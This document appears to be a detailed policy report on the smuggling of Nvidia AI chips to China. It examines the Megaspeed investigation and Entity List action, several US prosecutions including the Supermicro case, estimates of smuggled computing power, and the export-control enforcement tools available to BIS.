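The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) gave the official timeline in a joint statement on November 16. Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity while monitoring for chip diversion. In May 2025, it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. It needed both because Nvidia's chips often reach data centers through server makers, so Nvidia's invoices might not name the final customer.

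In June 2025, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. BIS agents also interviewed Alice Huang, then Megaspeed's chief executive, and carried out an end-use check, a visit to confirm that exported goods are where the exporter said they would be. The departments did not explain Nvidia's decision. A supplier may drop a customer because it has found evidence of smuggling or only because investigators are asking questions, so the decision is not an admission that chips had gone missing.

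After the inspection, the Justice Department took the lead in a criminal investigation. The departments did not say whether this was before or after August 2025. That month, Nvidia contacted the Commerce investigators directly and asked to meet one of them, a Commerce official told Reuters. Nvidia told the investigators that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had said it could communicate with them, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats open probe into Nvidia influence on US Megaspeed investigation* (2026). The New York Times later reported that Commerce halted its inquiry after Nvidia intervened.

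If the Justice Department had already taken over by August, Commerce had an ordinary reason to step back. If it took over later, Nvidia's approach could have influenced the decision. Some contact was normal because the investigators had asked Nvidia for records. Nvidia said it consults officials to answer questions and ask for guidance. On November 19, Representatives Gregory Meeks and Sydney Kamlager-Dove, both Democrats, asked Commerce whether it had let Nvidia interfere with enforcement. BIS replied that it conducts all enforcement "strictly by the book."

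### Singapore's separate inquiry

Singapore's police and customs service began their own investigation in February 2025, four months before the BIS visit. They suspected several companies, including Megaspeed, of making false declarations when buying servers. No foreign government had asked for the investigation, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). The investigators were looking for offences under Singapore law.

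The two governments describe the June 2025 inspection differently. The American departments said BIS carried it out "in conjunction with Singaporean law enforcement officials." The ministry called it a voluntary check by BIS on June 24 and said Singapore first learned of American interest in Megaspeed through it. Singapore's police interviewed Alice Huang the same day for their own case and impounded her passport.

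The servers had passed through Singapore on their way to Malaysia, and police wanted to know whether they had then gone somewhere else, contrary to the buyers' declarations. Declarations made in Singapore could not show this, so investigators also needed records from the countries of origin and destination. They sought information about Supermicro, an American server maker, which gave them limited cooperation. Singapore asked American officials for help on July 7, 2025, and has repeated the request to the Justice Department and the FBI several times since September 2025. The ministry says it has received little in response.

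American prosecutors may have had good reasons to withhold evidence during their own criminal investigation. But tracing a server from an American supplier through Singapore to Malaysia requires records from all three countries, and the Singapore police did not have them.

In February 2026, the police concluded that they did not have enough evidence to show that Alice Huang had committed an offence over the declarations, but found that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role in Megaspeed. They gave her a stern warning, returned her passport and barred her from returning to Singapore. The investigation of Megaspeed and six other people continues, although none of the six has been in Singapore since it began.

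Singapore's fraud case over server purchases began with three men in February 2025 and now involves four people and four companies. Police have seized or restricted more than S$56 million of assets in the case, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026). The ministry reports those charges separately from the unfinished Megaspeed investigation, so they are not evidence against Megaspeed.

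### The Entity List action

BIS filed the rule listing the seven companies (Federal Register document 2026-23999) on November 23, 2026. The company names and countries in the table come from Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026).

| Company | Listed under | Connection to the case |
|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed International Pte. Ltd. | Singapore | The cloud company |
| Swiftdata Pte. Ltd. | Singapore | Megaspeed's owner since November 2023 |
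| Apex Enterprise Solutions (Singapore) | Singapore | Alibaba subsidiary that paid to rent computing |
| Speedmatrix Sdn Bhd | Malaysia | Subsidiary that pledged its business to Apex |
| MSFusion Sdn. Bhd. | Malaysia | Subsidiary |
| PT Megaspeed International | Malaysia | Subsidiary |
| Megaspeed (Thailand) Co., Ltd. | Thailand | Subsidiary |

"PT" normally marks an Indonesian company, so the sixth entry may refer to Megaspeed's Indonesian business. The Australian subsidiary is not on the list, but the suspended Affiliates Rule would probably have covered it too.

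The listing changed less for AI chips than for other goods, because four days earlier BIS had begun requiring a licence to send AI chips to most buyers in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. The listing requires a licence to send Megaspeed anything subject to the EAR, including ordinary network equipment and spare parts, and BIS will review applications with a presumption of denial. Megaspeed can keep the chips it already has, but repairing its servers will become harder.

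BIS said there was a risk of the seven companies "being or becoming involved" in diversion to "unauthorized end uses or end users." That wording does not mention China or smuggling. It could describe servers being shipped out of Malaysia, or someone without permission taking control of servers that stay there.

### Whether chips went to China

In the most specific public allegation, The Information reported that Megaspeed and Speedmatrix shipped at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips to China over two years. *Scott Bessent says Treasury wanted to blacklist Megaspeed 'for months'* (Rogelberg, 2026) repeats the figure. Neither government has confirmed it.

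The $7.5 billion figure is also hard to reconcile with the $4.8 billion of purchases that the senators cited, because a company cannot ship more chips than it has obtained. The two totals may cover different suppliers or periods, or the larger one may use the higher prices that smuggled chips fetch in China. Until someone explains the difference, the larger total is a poor basis for estimating how much computing power China gained.

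Official statements are much more cautious. Commerce has publicly described only "suspicious activity," and Singapore's police were still investigating whether the servers had left Malaysia. AsiaOne notes that Megaspeed has not been found to have broken the rules, and the company says its business is lawful and complies with American export controls.

Jensen Huang, who returned as Nvidia's chief executive in late November, told a Senate hearing on December 3 that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He was talking about smuggling in general. In his written testimony, he wrote that he "did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China." He added that recent press reports had raised more questions and that Nvidia would continue to investigate (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*).

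A complete count of the chips would be better evidence than any of these statements. Megaspeed said on November 12 that it had hired an American law firm to inventory its processors and verify its compliance. The count will be most useful if the firm visits every site and compares serial numbers with the sellers' records. Even then, any missing chips could have gone to a buyer outside China. Warren and Coons have asked Commerce to preserve its records of inventory checks in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and other countries, which may already account for some of the chips.

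The answer would also affect estimates of how China gets its computing power. If Megaspeed had 150,000 Hopper chips and all of them went to China, they would make up about a third of the 452,000 H100-equivalents that Zakaria thinks smugglers delivered. If the chips are still in Malaysia and Chinese companies use them over the internet, they belong in his estimate of rented computing instead.

### Whether Chinese customers rented chips lawfully

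Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, Apex, paid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion in advance to rent computing in Southeast Asia, a person familiar with the deal told Reuters. Reuters did not report how much went to Megaspeed. In return, Apex received a claim on some of the companies' assets. The Financial Times reported that Speedmatrix pledged its entire business.

A large contract to rent computing to a Chinese customer was generally legal under BIS's earlier position, and such a contract is not evidence that any chips went missing.

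BIS could still argue, as it might about the Jakarta deal, that the headquarters test covered the original sale. The advance payment gives that argument some support, because Alibaba may in effect have financed the purchase. But the person who described the deal said such payments are common between data center companies and their customers. The public accounts also do not show whether Alibaba chose the servers or had sole use of them.

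The collateral could cause a separate problem. If Speedmatrix failed to provide the computing and Apex took over its servers, a Chinese-owned company would control them. That would probably be an in-country transfer requiring a licence, even if the servers stayed in place. The pledge alone is less likely to count as a transfer, because Speedmatrix still has the servers.

Alibaba calls the listing of Apex "erroneous," says Apex has never diverted restricted chips, and promises to use "all legal avenues" against the decision. BIS has not publicly accused Apex of a particular transaction. But it listed a customer alongside the companies that held the chips, which suggests it was worried about the rental and financing arrangements as well as smuggling.

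Megaspeed may also need a licence under the November rule to keep serving Chinese customers. The Entity List's presumption of denial would probably override that rule's case-by-case review for Megaspeed and Apex.

### Whether Megaspeed was run from China

If Megaspeed was effectively headquartered in China, every sale of AI chips to it since November 17, 2023 needed a licence under the headquarters test, even if every server is still in Malaysia.

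On paper, Megaspeed is a Singapore company with a Singaporean owner and director. But the ministry says Alice Huang, the company's chief executive, chairperson and one of its "key controllers," was a Hong Kong resident not based in Singapore. If she directed the business from Hong Kong, which BIS counts as part of China, the test may have applied to Megaspeed. The ministry does not say where she worked, and a chief executive can live in one country while most of the management is in another.

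Swiftdata took over Megaspeed in the same month the headquarters test came into force. The change put a Singapore parent at the top of the registry records, but the ministry's description suggests that Alice Huang kept some control. This would fit either a nominee arrangement or a genuine sale in which she stayed on to run the company, and the timing may be a coincidence.

Reporters' visits to the Singapore offices were largely inconclusive. They could not get into Megaspeed's registered address, and they found an interior design firm at Swiftdata's. Tan, who now signs statements as Megaspeed's chairman and chief executive, has not been located. Megaspeed must run its billions of dollars of servers from somewhere and, like New Matrix in Beijing, may work from an unregistered address.

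BIS listed Megaspeed under Singapore and did not declare it a Chinese company. If BIS or a court later did, Nvidia could not easily blame its sales to Megaspeed on the confusion over the AI Diffusion Rule, which began only weeks before Nvidia put the company on its no-sell list. Most of those sales presumably came earlier.

Nvidia's liability would also depend on what it knew. Jensen Huang testified that he believed Nvidia "has not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting." The EAR's standard of knowledge is broader than belief and can include ignored warning signs. His answer also doesn't address where Megaspeed had its headquarters. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent asked whether Nvidia knew its client and suggested that it had sold to "pass-through shell companies," according to The Straits Times' *US blacklists S’pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal*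 (2026). Nvidia has since created the post of chief compliance officer and a board committee on export controls.

### The 17 months before the listing

BIS inspected Megaspeed in June 2025 but did not list it until November 2026. For most of that time, the main barrier to new purchases was Nvidia's no-sell list, a company policy that Nvidia could reverse and that did not legally bind dealers in used servers. If Nvidia applied the policy strictly, the delay may have given Megaspeed few additional chips, but the government was relying on a supplier to enforce a restriction that the government had not imposed.

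BIS eventually acted on the basis of risk, so a lack of proof does not explain the delay. Megaspeed knew about the inquiry from the day of the inspection, and The New York Times reported on it in October 2025, so a wish to keep a criminal investigation quiet would probably not fully explain the delay either.

Trade diplomacy is a more likely explanation for much of the wait. Before the Megaspeed action, BIS had not added anyone to the Entity List since October 2025. It had also held off listing more than 100 companies that officials considered security risks, including the AI developer DeepSeek, as the administration tried to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. Megaspeed may therefore have benefited from a general freeze. The freeze does not explain the first four months after the inspection, when BIS was still adding companies, but a listing can easily take that long.

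Bessent blamed the Commerce Department. On November 13, he said the Treasury, War (formerly Defense) and State departments and the US Trade Representative had supported a listing "for months," but that "Commerce has the pen." A committee of Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, Treasury decides on additions by majority vote. If Bessent is right, supporters of listing Megaspeed may have had enough votes, which would suggest that Commerce did not put the question to the committee. No one has published a record of the committee's deliberations.

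The case had by then become a political scandal. In October, The New York Times reported that American officials suspected Alice Huang of working for Chinese intelligence. Reuters could not verify the allegation and China denies it, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Jensen Huang acknowledged a close relationship with her, which raised doubts about how carefully Nvidia had vetted Megaspeed and why it had contacted investigators. He testified that he never gave her confidential information.

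Criticism came from both parties. In a letter published by the Senate Finance Committee (2026), Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Richard Neal, both Democrats, cited the reported suspension of the Megaspeed inquiry as a reason to worry about how Commerce vets Chinese chip buyers. Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, requested briefings from Commerce and Nvidia (*Chairman Guthrie Requests Briefings from Nvidia and Department of Commerce Over Megaspeed*). After the listing, Republican Senator Pete Ricketts said Commerce still had to explain why it had taken so long.

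The government's fullest answer is the joint statement, which credits Commerce with starting the investigation and promises to pursue any crimes. It does not mention Nvidia's contact with investigators in August 2025 or explain why BIS had not listed Megaspeed. BIS acted a week later, ten days after Bessent's complaint, without announcing any new evidence. Public pressure probably sped up the decision, though BIS may have had unpublished evidence. The Senate Banking Committee has authorized a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick if he does not appear voluntarily on December 17.

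## Prosecutions for smuggling AI servers

On December 8, 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese executive, with conspiring to send Nvidia servers to China, partly on behalf of Megaspeed, which BIS had put on the Entity List two weeks earlier. They added Shao to a case they had opened in March against three people linked to the American server maker Supermicro. Megaspeed is not a defendant.

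In their November statement on Megaspeed, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice counted 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration but did not name the cases. The six cases in the table had 16 individual defendants at the time, and counting a Texas company that pleaded guilty along with its owner would bring the total to 17. All six concern China.

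| Case | Goods and value | Period and route | Charges | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, August 2025: Geng and Yang | AI chips worth tens of millions of dollars | 2022–2025, through Singapore and Malaysia | Violating export controls | Arrested |
| Florida, November 2025: Ho, Raymond, Li and Chen | 400 A100s exported; agents stopped 50 H200s | 2023–2025, through Malaysia and Thailand | Conspiracy to export illegally | Arrested |
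| Texas, December 2025: Hsu, his company Hao Global and two others | H100s and H200s worth $160 million, exported or attempted | 2024–2025, partly through Singapore and Malaysia | Smuggling; export conspiracy | Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty |
| New York, March 2026: Liaw, Chang and Sun; Shao added in December | Servers worth $2.5 billion | 2023–2025, through Taiwan and Southeast Asia | Conspiracies to break export controls, smuggle and defraud the United States | Sun pleaded guilty; Liaw pleaded not guilty |
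| Georgia, March 2026: Zheng, Kelly and English | Orders for 1,250 servers, the first worth $170 million | 2023–2024, through Thailand | Conspiracy to smuggle and break export controls | Charged; neither sale went through |
| California, October 2026: Lui | Servers worth more than $300 million | 2023–2024, through Malaysia and Singapore | Export conspiracy, smuggling, money-laundering conspiracy | Arrested |

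Apart from the guilty pleas, these are allegations. The dollar figures also measure different things. Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, totals four of the cases at about $974 million. That includes only $510 million from the New York case, the amount prosecutors trace to China over a few weeks. Counting the full $2.5 billion from that case would bring the total to nearly $3 billion.

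### The Supermicro case

Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded Supermicro in 1993 and sat on its board. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer." The following account comes mainly from the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*.

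The scheme depended on a Southeast Asian intermediary that prosecutors call Company-1. It ordered servers from Supermicro as if for its own use. Supermicro often assembled them in the United States and shipped them to Taiwan, from where they went to Company-1. A logistics company then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. In much of Southeast Asia, a locally owned company could buy the servers without the licence a Chinese buyer would have needed.

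Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Servers worth at least $510 million went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. The conspirators may have been rushing to ship them before May 15, when exporters were due to start complying with the AI Diffusion Rule and its worldwide licence requirement.

In the other cases, the first Georgia order averaged about $227,000 per server, and one of Lui's orders averaged about $281,000. At those prices, $510 million would buy roughly 1,800 to 2,200 servers, and $2.5 billion would buy 9,000 to 11,000. An FBI official said the defendants diverted "hundreds of servers", but the number was probably much higher.

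Supermicro's own compliance staff became suspicious as the orders grew, and they held up shipments and started audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. One problem was that Company-1 did not have enough data center space for everything it was buying. Prosecutors allege that Chang helped produce false leases to explain this and arranged for a "friendly" auditor, and that he and Liaw worked to get the holds lifted.

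The inspections failed because the defendants had allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of non-working replicas after the real servers left for China. Supermicro's auditors saw some of the replicas in August 2025. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker preparing some of the same replicas for a Commerce Department inspection that December.

The Justice Department has not explained what first led investigators to Company-1. The compliance holds show that people inside Supermicro had doubts well before the March 2026 arrests, but the sales continued. Much of the evidence prosecutors describe comes from the effort to hide the scheme, including the warehouse footage and messages about where in China to deliver the servers.

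### Pleas and new charges

Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice. He was accused of making false statements to a Commerce officer at the December inspection, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). His plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed, but it does not establish what Liaw or Chang knew.

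Liaw denies the charges. *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026) reports that the court postponed his trial from November until March 2027. His lawyer had told the court about a grand jury subpoena to Supermicro that could matter to the defense. *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Chang, a Taiwanese citizen, had not appeared in court by October and that a judge will sentence Sun in September 2027. Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro, which says its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme.

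In August, Taiwan indicted nine people for allegedly forging documents to cover up illegal server exports to China. They include a senior manager at Nvidia and two Supermicro employees, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026). Taiwanese prosecutors can reach people on the island whom American agents would struggle to arrest.

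The December indictment, announced in the Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026), replaces the March indictment for Liaw and Chang and adds Shao as a defendant. Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026) puts the number of servers at more than 1,000. Prosecutors allege that Shao used his companies to hide that he was ordering servers for Megaspeed and for customers in China, some with ties to the Chinese military, according to ChinaTechNews' *CEO linked to Megaspeed charged with conspiring to divert Nvidia chips* (2026).

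When BIS listed Megaspeed, it cited only a risk of diversion. Prosecutors now allege that servers went to China on the company's behalf. They will have to prove that Shao was acting for Megaspeed, which has said that its business is lawful.

### How the smaller cases came to light

The purchase in the Georgia case failed because of an email. In October 2023, Tommy Shad English ordered 750 servers from a California company in the name of a Thai business, and certified that they were not going to China or any other country with heightened export requirements. He later paid more than $20 million toward the order. When the seller began its compliance review in January 2024, English asked it to copy two partners on the email. The seller noticed that one of them, Stanley Yi Zheng, ran a company based in China, and that nobody from the Thai business was included.

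According to the Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*, the seller replied that "China is an embargoed country restricted by the US government" and that American companies could not freely sell to buyers headquartered in China. The restriction based on a buyer's headquarters was then only two months old. The chipmaker could not verify the Thai buyer, and the sale fell through. A second order, for 500 servers, failed later that year.

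The prosecutors' complaint includes text messages in which the defendants discussed their plans. When Matthew Kelly drafted a message to possible partners that mentioned Chinese customers, Zheng told him to take out the reference to China because it would draw attention to an embargo violation. Kelly said he had already told other people, and Zheng assured him that "no one can hold it as evidence."

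In the Texas case, investigators got a tip in May 2025 about pallets of Nvidia chips in a New Jersey warehouse. Two days later, agents, one of them undercover, saw workers replacing Nvidia's labels with those of a company that probably did not exist. BIS took the chips. The people expecting them thought the undercover agent had stolen them, and one offered $1 million to get them back.

*Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025), a sworn statement by a BIS agent, alleges that Benlin Yuan, the president of a Virginia technology company with a Beijing parent, then helped send employees to check the chips before the $1 million was paid. Fox also alleges that Yuan worked on a false story for BIS about who the customer was, and that he joined the conspiracy only in late May 2025.

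Alan Hao Hsu pleaded guilty, as did his company, Hao Global, which bought at least $60 million of chips. Citing the plea deal, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates that 1,776 H100s probably reached China. At $60 million, that would be about $34,000 a chip. Much of the $160 million of chips that prosecutors attribute to the wider scheme may therefore never have reached China.

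Greg Lui's case took much longer to reach court. His California company, EarthMade, received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies between January and October 2024, according to *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026). One order of 27 servers allegedly went through Kuala Lumpur to a buyer in China, as a co-conspirator later told a Malaysian official. An FBI official quoted in the Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) alleged that Lui sold to the Chinese government. Agents arrested Lui on October 1, 2026, about two years after the payments ended.

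The two oldest cases involve fewer chips. The Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* announced the arrests of the four Florida defendants, who allegedly used a company with a real estate name to buy Nvidia chips. Prosecutors say they exported 400 A100s, which have about as much computing power as 126 H100s. Epoch AI estimates that the shipments in the first California case, described in the Justice Department's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint*, came to about 1,600 H100s.

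### AI servers sent to Russia

The best-documented case involving another D:5 country comes from trade records. In October 2024, Bloomberg reported that Shreya Life Sciences, an Indian pharmaceutical company, had exported 1,111 Dell PowerEdge XE9680 servers, worth about $300 million, to Russia between April and August of that year. Each server holds eight AI chips, usually Nvidia H100s, so the shipments could have contained nearly 8,900 chips. Many of the servers had reached India from Malaysia.

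Trade records list the servers' model and price but do not prove what was inside each box. The price of about $270,000 each supports the report, because buyers in the American cases paid roughly the same for servers full of AI chips.

Exports of AI chips to Malaysia and India did not then need a licence, and India had not joined the Western sanctions on Russia. Indian customs officers therefore had little reason under their own law to stop the servers, even though reexporting them without a BIS licence broke American rules.

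There is much less evidence of smuggling to other D:5 countries. Supermicro had already pleaded guilty in 2006 to breaking export rules over computer parts that went to Iran (Fortune, 2026), but those were ordinary motherboards, exported long before BIS controlled AI chips. Russia, Iran and North Korea all have military reasons to want AI chips, and a few hundred would be enough for many projects. A shipment that small is easy to miss, so the lack of cases is only weak evidence that no smuggling has happened.

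### How many chips smugglers have delivered

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) gives the most detailed current estimate of the total smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Its median is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's AI computing power.

Epoch AI used two methods. The first starts with public allegations of diverted or missing chips, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch reduced this total to allow for false or exaggerated claims and chips that never reached China, then scaled it up on the assumption that authorities and journalists detect about a quarter of smuggling. The resulting median estimate was 530,000.

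For its second method, Epoch multiplied the estimated number of vendors in China by the number of chips each sells in a year, then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. For 2024, it assumed between 38 and 150 vendors, most selling between 200 and 12,000 chips. This method gave a median of 700,000.

The detection rate is the biggest weakness in Epoch's estimate. Epoch based it partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, and the rate for server smuggling may be quite different. The true total would be 1.25 times the known cases if investigators find 80% of smuggling, and ten times if they find 10%.

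The first method also depends heavily on two cases. Supermicro accounts for about 141,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents and Megaspeed for about 111,000, or 89% between them. The Megaspeed figure is based on a gap of 50,000 between the chips Megaspeed imported and those Nvidia counted at its sites, and Epoch allows that none of these may have been smuggled. Epoch treated the two cases as separate, so it may have counted some chips twice if some of the Supermicro servers were for Megaspeed, as prosecutors now allege.

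Combining the two methods makes the final range look more certain than it is. Epoch acknowledges that averaging them narrows the range and raises the median. The methods also share some evidence, because several brokers appear in both sets of cases.

Older estimates were lower, mainly because they cover an earlier period. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took about 140,000 chips to China in 2024, with a range of tens of thousands to several hundred thousand. It found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese marketplaces, implying a stock of around 100,000 H100s. But sellers can advertise chips they do not have, and several may list the same ones. Zakaria's estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 builds on the CNAS figure. Epoch's estimate is higher, largely because Epoch assumes that about half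 the chips smuggled in 2025 were the more powerful Blackwells.

Customs data provide separate evidence of possible smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The $3.2 billion gap would buy about 100,000 chips at $30,000 each. Smugglers might well lie to Malaysian customs but declare the servers truthfully in China, where selling the chips is legal.

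The gap also has innocent explanations. China records imports by where the goods were made, while an exporting country usually records exports by where it believes the goods are going. A server made in Malaysia, sold to a company in Singapore and then lawfully resold to China would appear in only one of the two totals. Some servers contain no controlled chips. The gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling but would be weak evidence of it without the criminal cases.

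### Smuggled, rented and licensed chips

Smuggling probably gives China less computing power than renting does, but a good deal more than licensed H200 sales had by November 2026.

| Source of computing | H100-equivalents | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1.03 million (600,000 to 1.8 million) | Zakaria's 2026 estimate |
| Smuggled by the end of 2025 | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) | Epoch AI |
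| Licensed in 2026 | about 880,000 | Nvidia and AMD chips that BIS approved |
| Probably delivered under licence | about 80,000 | Nvidia's reported sales, at $30,000 a chip |

The ranges for renting and smuggling overlap so much that their ranking could be wrong. King's lower limit for renting, 670,000, is almost the same as Epoch's median for smuggling. The categories also cover different dates.

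There may also be a large stock of licensed chips outside the mainland. *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* (Mills, 2026) cites a New York Times report that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in November, waiting for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. That would be nearly as much computing as smugglers had delivered by the end of 2025. But 600,000 chips would be worth about $18 billion, many times the $2.4 billion of sales to China that Nvidia reported that month. Either most of the chips had not yet been sold or the number is too high.

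If Beijing let licensed H200s in, smuggled ones would be worth much less, because Chinese companies could buy the chips openly. Licensed sales would not remove the demand for Blackwells, which BIS still does not allow China to buy. Epoch found that Blackwells were already about half of what smugglers delivered in 2025. The November rule on renting could push some customers toward smuggling, since it is one of the few remaining ways to get large numbers of the best chips.

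### Whether the prosecutions show that enforcement works

The Commerce and Justice departments say the cases show an "extremely strong track record" of catching chip smugglers. Some cases support this claim. The Georgia defendants never received a server. In the Texas case, agents stopped the chips in the New Jersey warehouse from leaving the country, though earlier shipments had reached China and Hong Kong. Epoch also thinks that disrupting several large operations may have reduced the flow of smuggled chips since 2025.

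Prices in China also support the government's position. Smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times their original price, according to Epoch. In one deal that journalists documented, the markup was about 28%, and in another the price roughly doubled. Buyers would not pay that much if the chips were easy to get, so the controls and the risk of prosecution make smuggled chips more expensive.

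But a markup that large also gives smugglers a strong reason to continue, and prosecutors usually act after the chips have gone. Company-1 had bought $2.5 billion of servers before anyone was arrested. Jailing a broker in California may deter other brokers, but the Justice Department has not reported recovering the servers that ended up in China, and the Chinese companies using them are mostly out of its reach.

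The Georgia and New York cases also show that a seller's compliance checks work much less well when its own executives want the deal to go through. Compliance staff at both sellers noticed something wrong. In the Georgia case, they stopped the sale. At Supermicro, the seller in the New York case, the sales went on, and the people allegedly trying to get around the compliance staff included a co-founder.

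The number of prosecutions cannot settle the argument, because it would rise if smuggling increased or if investigators got better at finding it. Critics also cannot cite Epoch's detection rate as proof that three-quarters of smuggling goes unnoticed, because Epoch assumed that figure. The critics do have the better case for 2024 and 2025, since even the low end of Epoch's range, 290,000 H100-equivalents, is more than three times the number of H200s that probably reached China under licence in 2026.

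It is too early to say the same about 2026. Most of the big arrests came that year, and no one has yet published a comparable estimate of what smugglers delivered after them. The price of a Blackwell server in China would be a better indicator of whether enforcement is working than the next indictment. If enforcement is cutting off supply, the markup on smuggled servers should rise, unless Chinese buyers have found another source.

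## Inspections, penalties and chip location checks

BIS has tools that are faster than prosecution and require less proof, but they do little against a shell company whose owners are willing to abandon it. In December 2026, Congress was close to adding another tool by requiring security measures that would help officials detect the diversion of exported AI chips.

### How the tools differ

| Tool | What triggers it | Proof needed | Speed | Whom it reaches |
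|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence conditions | An application to export | No wrongdoing | Apply as soon as BIS grants the licence | The exporter and others named in the licence |
| "Is informed" letter | A risk BIS sees in a product or customer | No wrongdoing | Takes effect on receipt | Only the company that receives it |
| End-use check | An application, a past shipment or a tip | No wrongdoing | Often weeks to arrange | Buyers whose governments allow the visit |
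| Entity List | A foreign party that officials consider a risk | Specific facts that give reasonable cause | Often months of review, then immediate | Anyone who supplies the listed party |
| Temporary denial order | A violation that is about to happen | Evidence that it is imminent | Days; lasts up to 180 days and BIS can renew it | The named party and anyone who trades American goods with it |
| Civil fine | A past violation | More likely than not; usually no need to show intent | Often years | Companies and people BIS can make pay |
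| Criminal charge | A deliberate violation | Beyond a reasonable doubt | Often years | People the United States can arrest or extradite |
| Voluntary disclosure | A company finds its own violation | The company supplies it | Up to the company | Companies that want a lighter penalty |
| Rewards for informants (proposed) | An insider's report | Information that leads to a penalty | Not yet law | Employees and business partners |

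BIS uses an "is informed" letter to tell a particular company that it needs a licence for certain exports. BIS can send one without changing its regulations, so it can control a new chip within days. But the letter does not bind the company's competitors or resellers, so server makers were less certain than Nvidia of the rules for Chinese subsidiaries.

Officials can put a company on the Entity List if it poses a significant risk of becoming involved in harmful activity, as they did with Megaspeed. A temporary denial order is broader than most Entity List entries because it also stops the named party from taking part in exports of American goods to anyone else. BIS used these orders against Russian airlines in 2022. Such an order would suit a freight company about to ship servers to China, if BIS learns of the shipment in time.

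BIS needs the host government's cooperation to inspect a site abroad, such as a data center in Hangzhou. This makes it harder to enforce the conditions on H200s licensed for China. Under a policy in place since 2022, if a government obstructs a check for 60 days, BIS can put the uninspected company on its Unverified List, which takes away licence exceptions. After another 60 days, it can begin moving the company to the Entity List. The problem hardly arises for Iran or North Korea, because BIS does not license AI chips for those countries. Any useful inspection would take place in the third country the chips passed through.

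### Fines, prison and disclosure

The maximum civil fine per violation is twice the value of the transaction or about $374,000, the amount BIS set in 2025, whichever is greater. For AI servers, twice the value is usually greater. A single server worth $270,000 could bring a fine of $540,000.

In February 2026, Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking equipment, agreed to pay $252 million over shipments to the Chinese foundry SMIC through South Korea. The penalty was the maximum allowed, twice the equipment's value of about $126 million.

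A criminal violation carries up to 20 years in prison, as Dennis notes, and a fine of up to $1 million. Prosecutors have to show that the defendant knew the conduct was illegal, so text messages about hiding China's role are important evidence in the smuggling cases. BIS can fine a company for most violations without proving that anyone meant to break the rules.

When a company reports its own violation, BIS usually starts from about half the fine it would otherwise consider. This gives an established server maker a good reason to come forward if it discovers that a customer was a front, but gives no such reason to people who set up a company to smuggle.

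The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay people who report export violations to BIS and protect them from retaliation. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent on May 20, 2026, but the House had not taken it up, according to wtfvote.us' bill tracker, *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025). The Securities and Exchange Commission already runs a similar program for financial fraud, which pays informants 10% to 30% of what it collects in large cases. At those rates, someone who exposed violations on the scale of the Applied Materials case could earn at least $25 million. A reward might persuade people in the position of Supermicro's compliance staff to report violations to BIS.

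### The claim of an eighteen-fold rise in penalties

In their November statement on Megaspeed, the Departments of Commerce and Justice said Commerce had raised monetary penalties to new highs, "an eighteen-fold increase over the Biden administration." They gave no amounts and did not explain what they were comparing.

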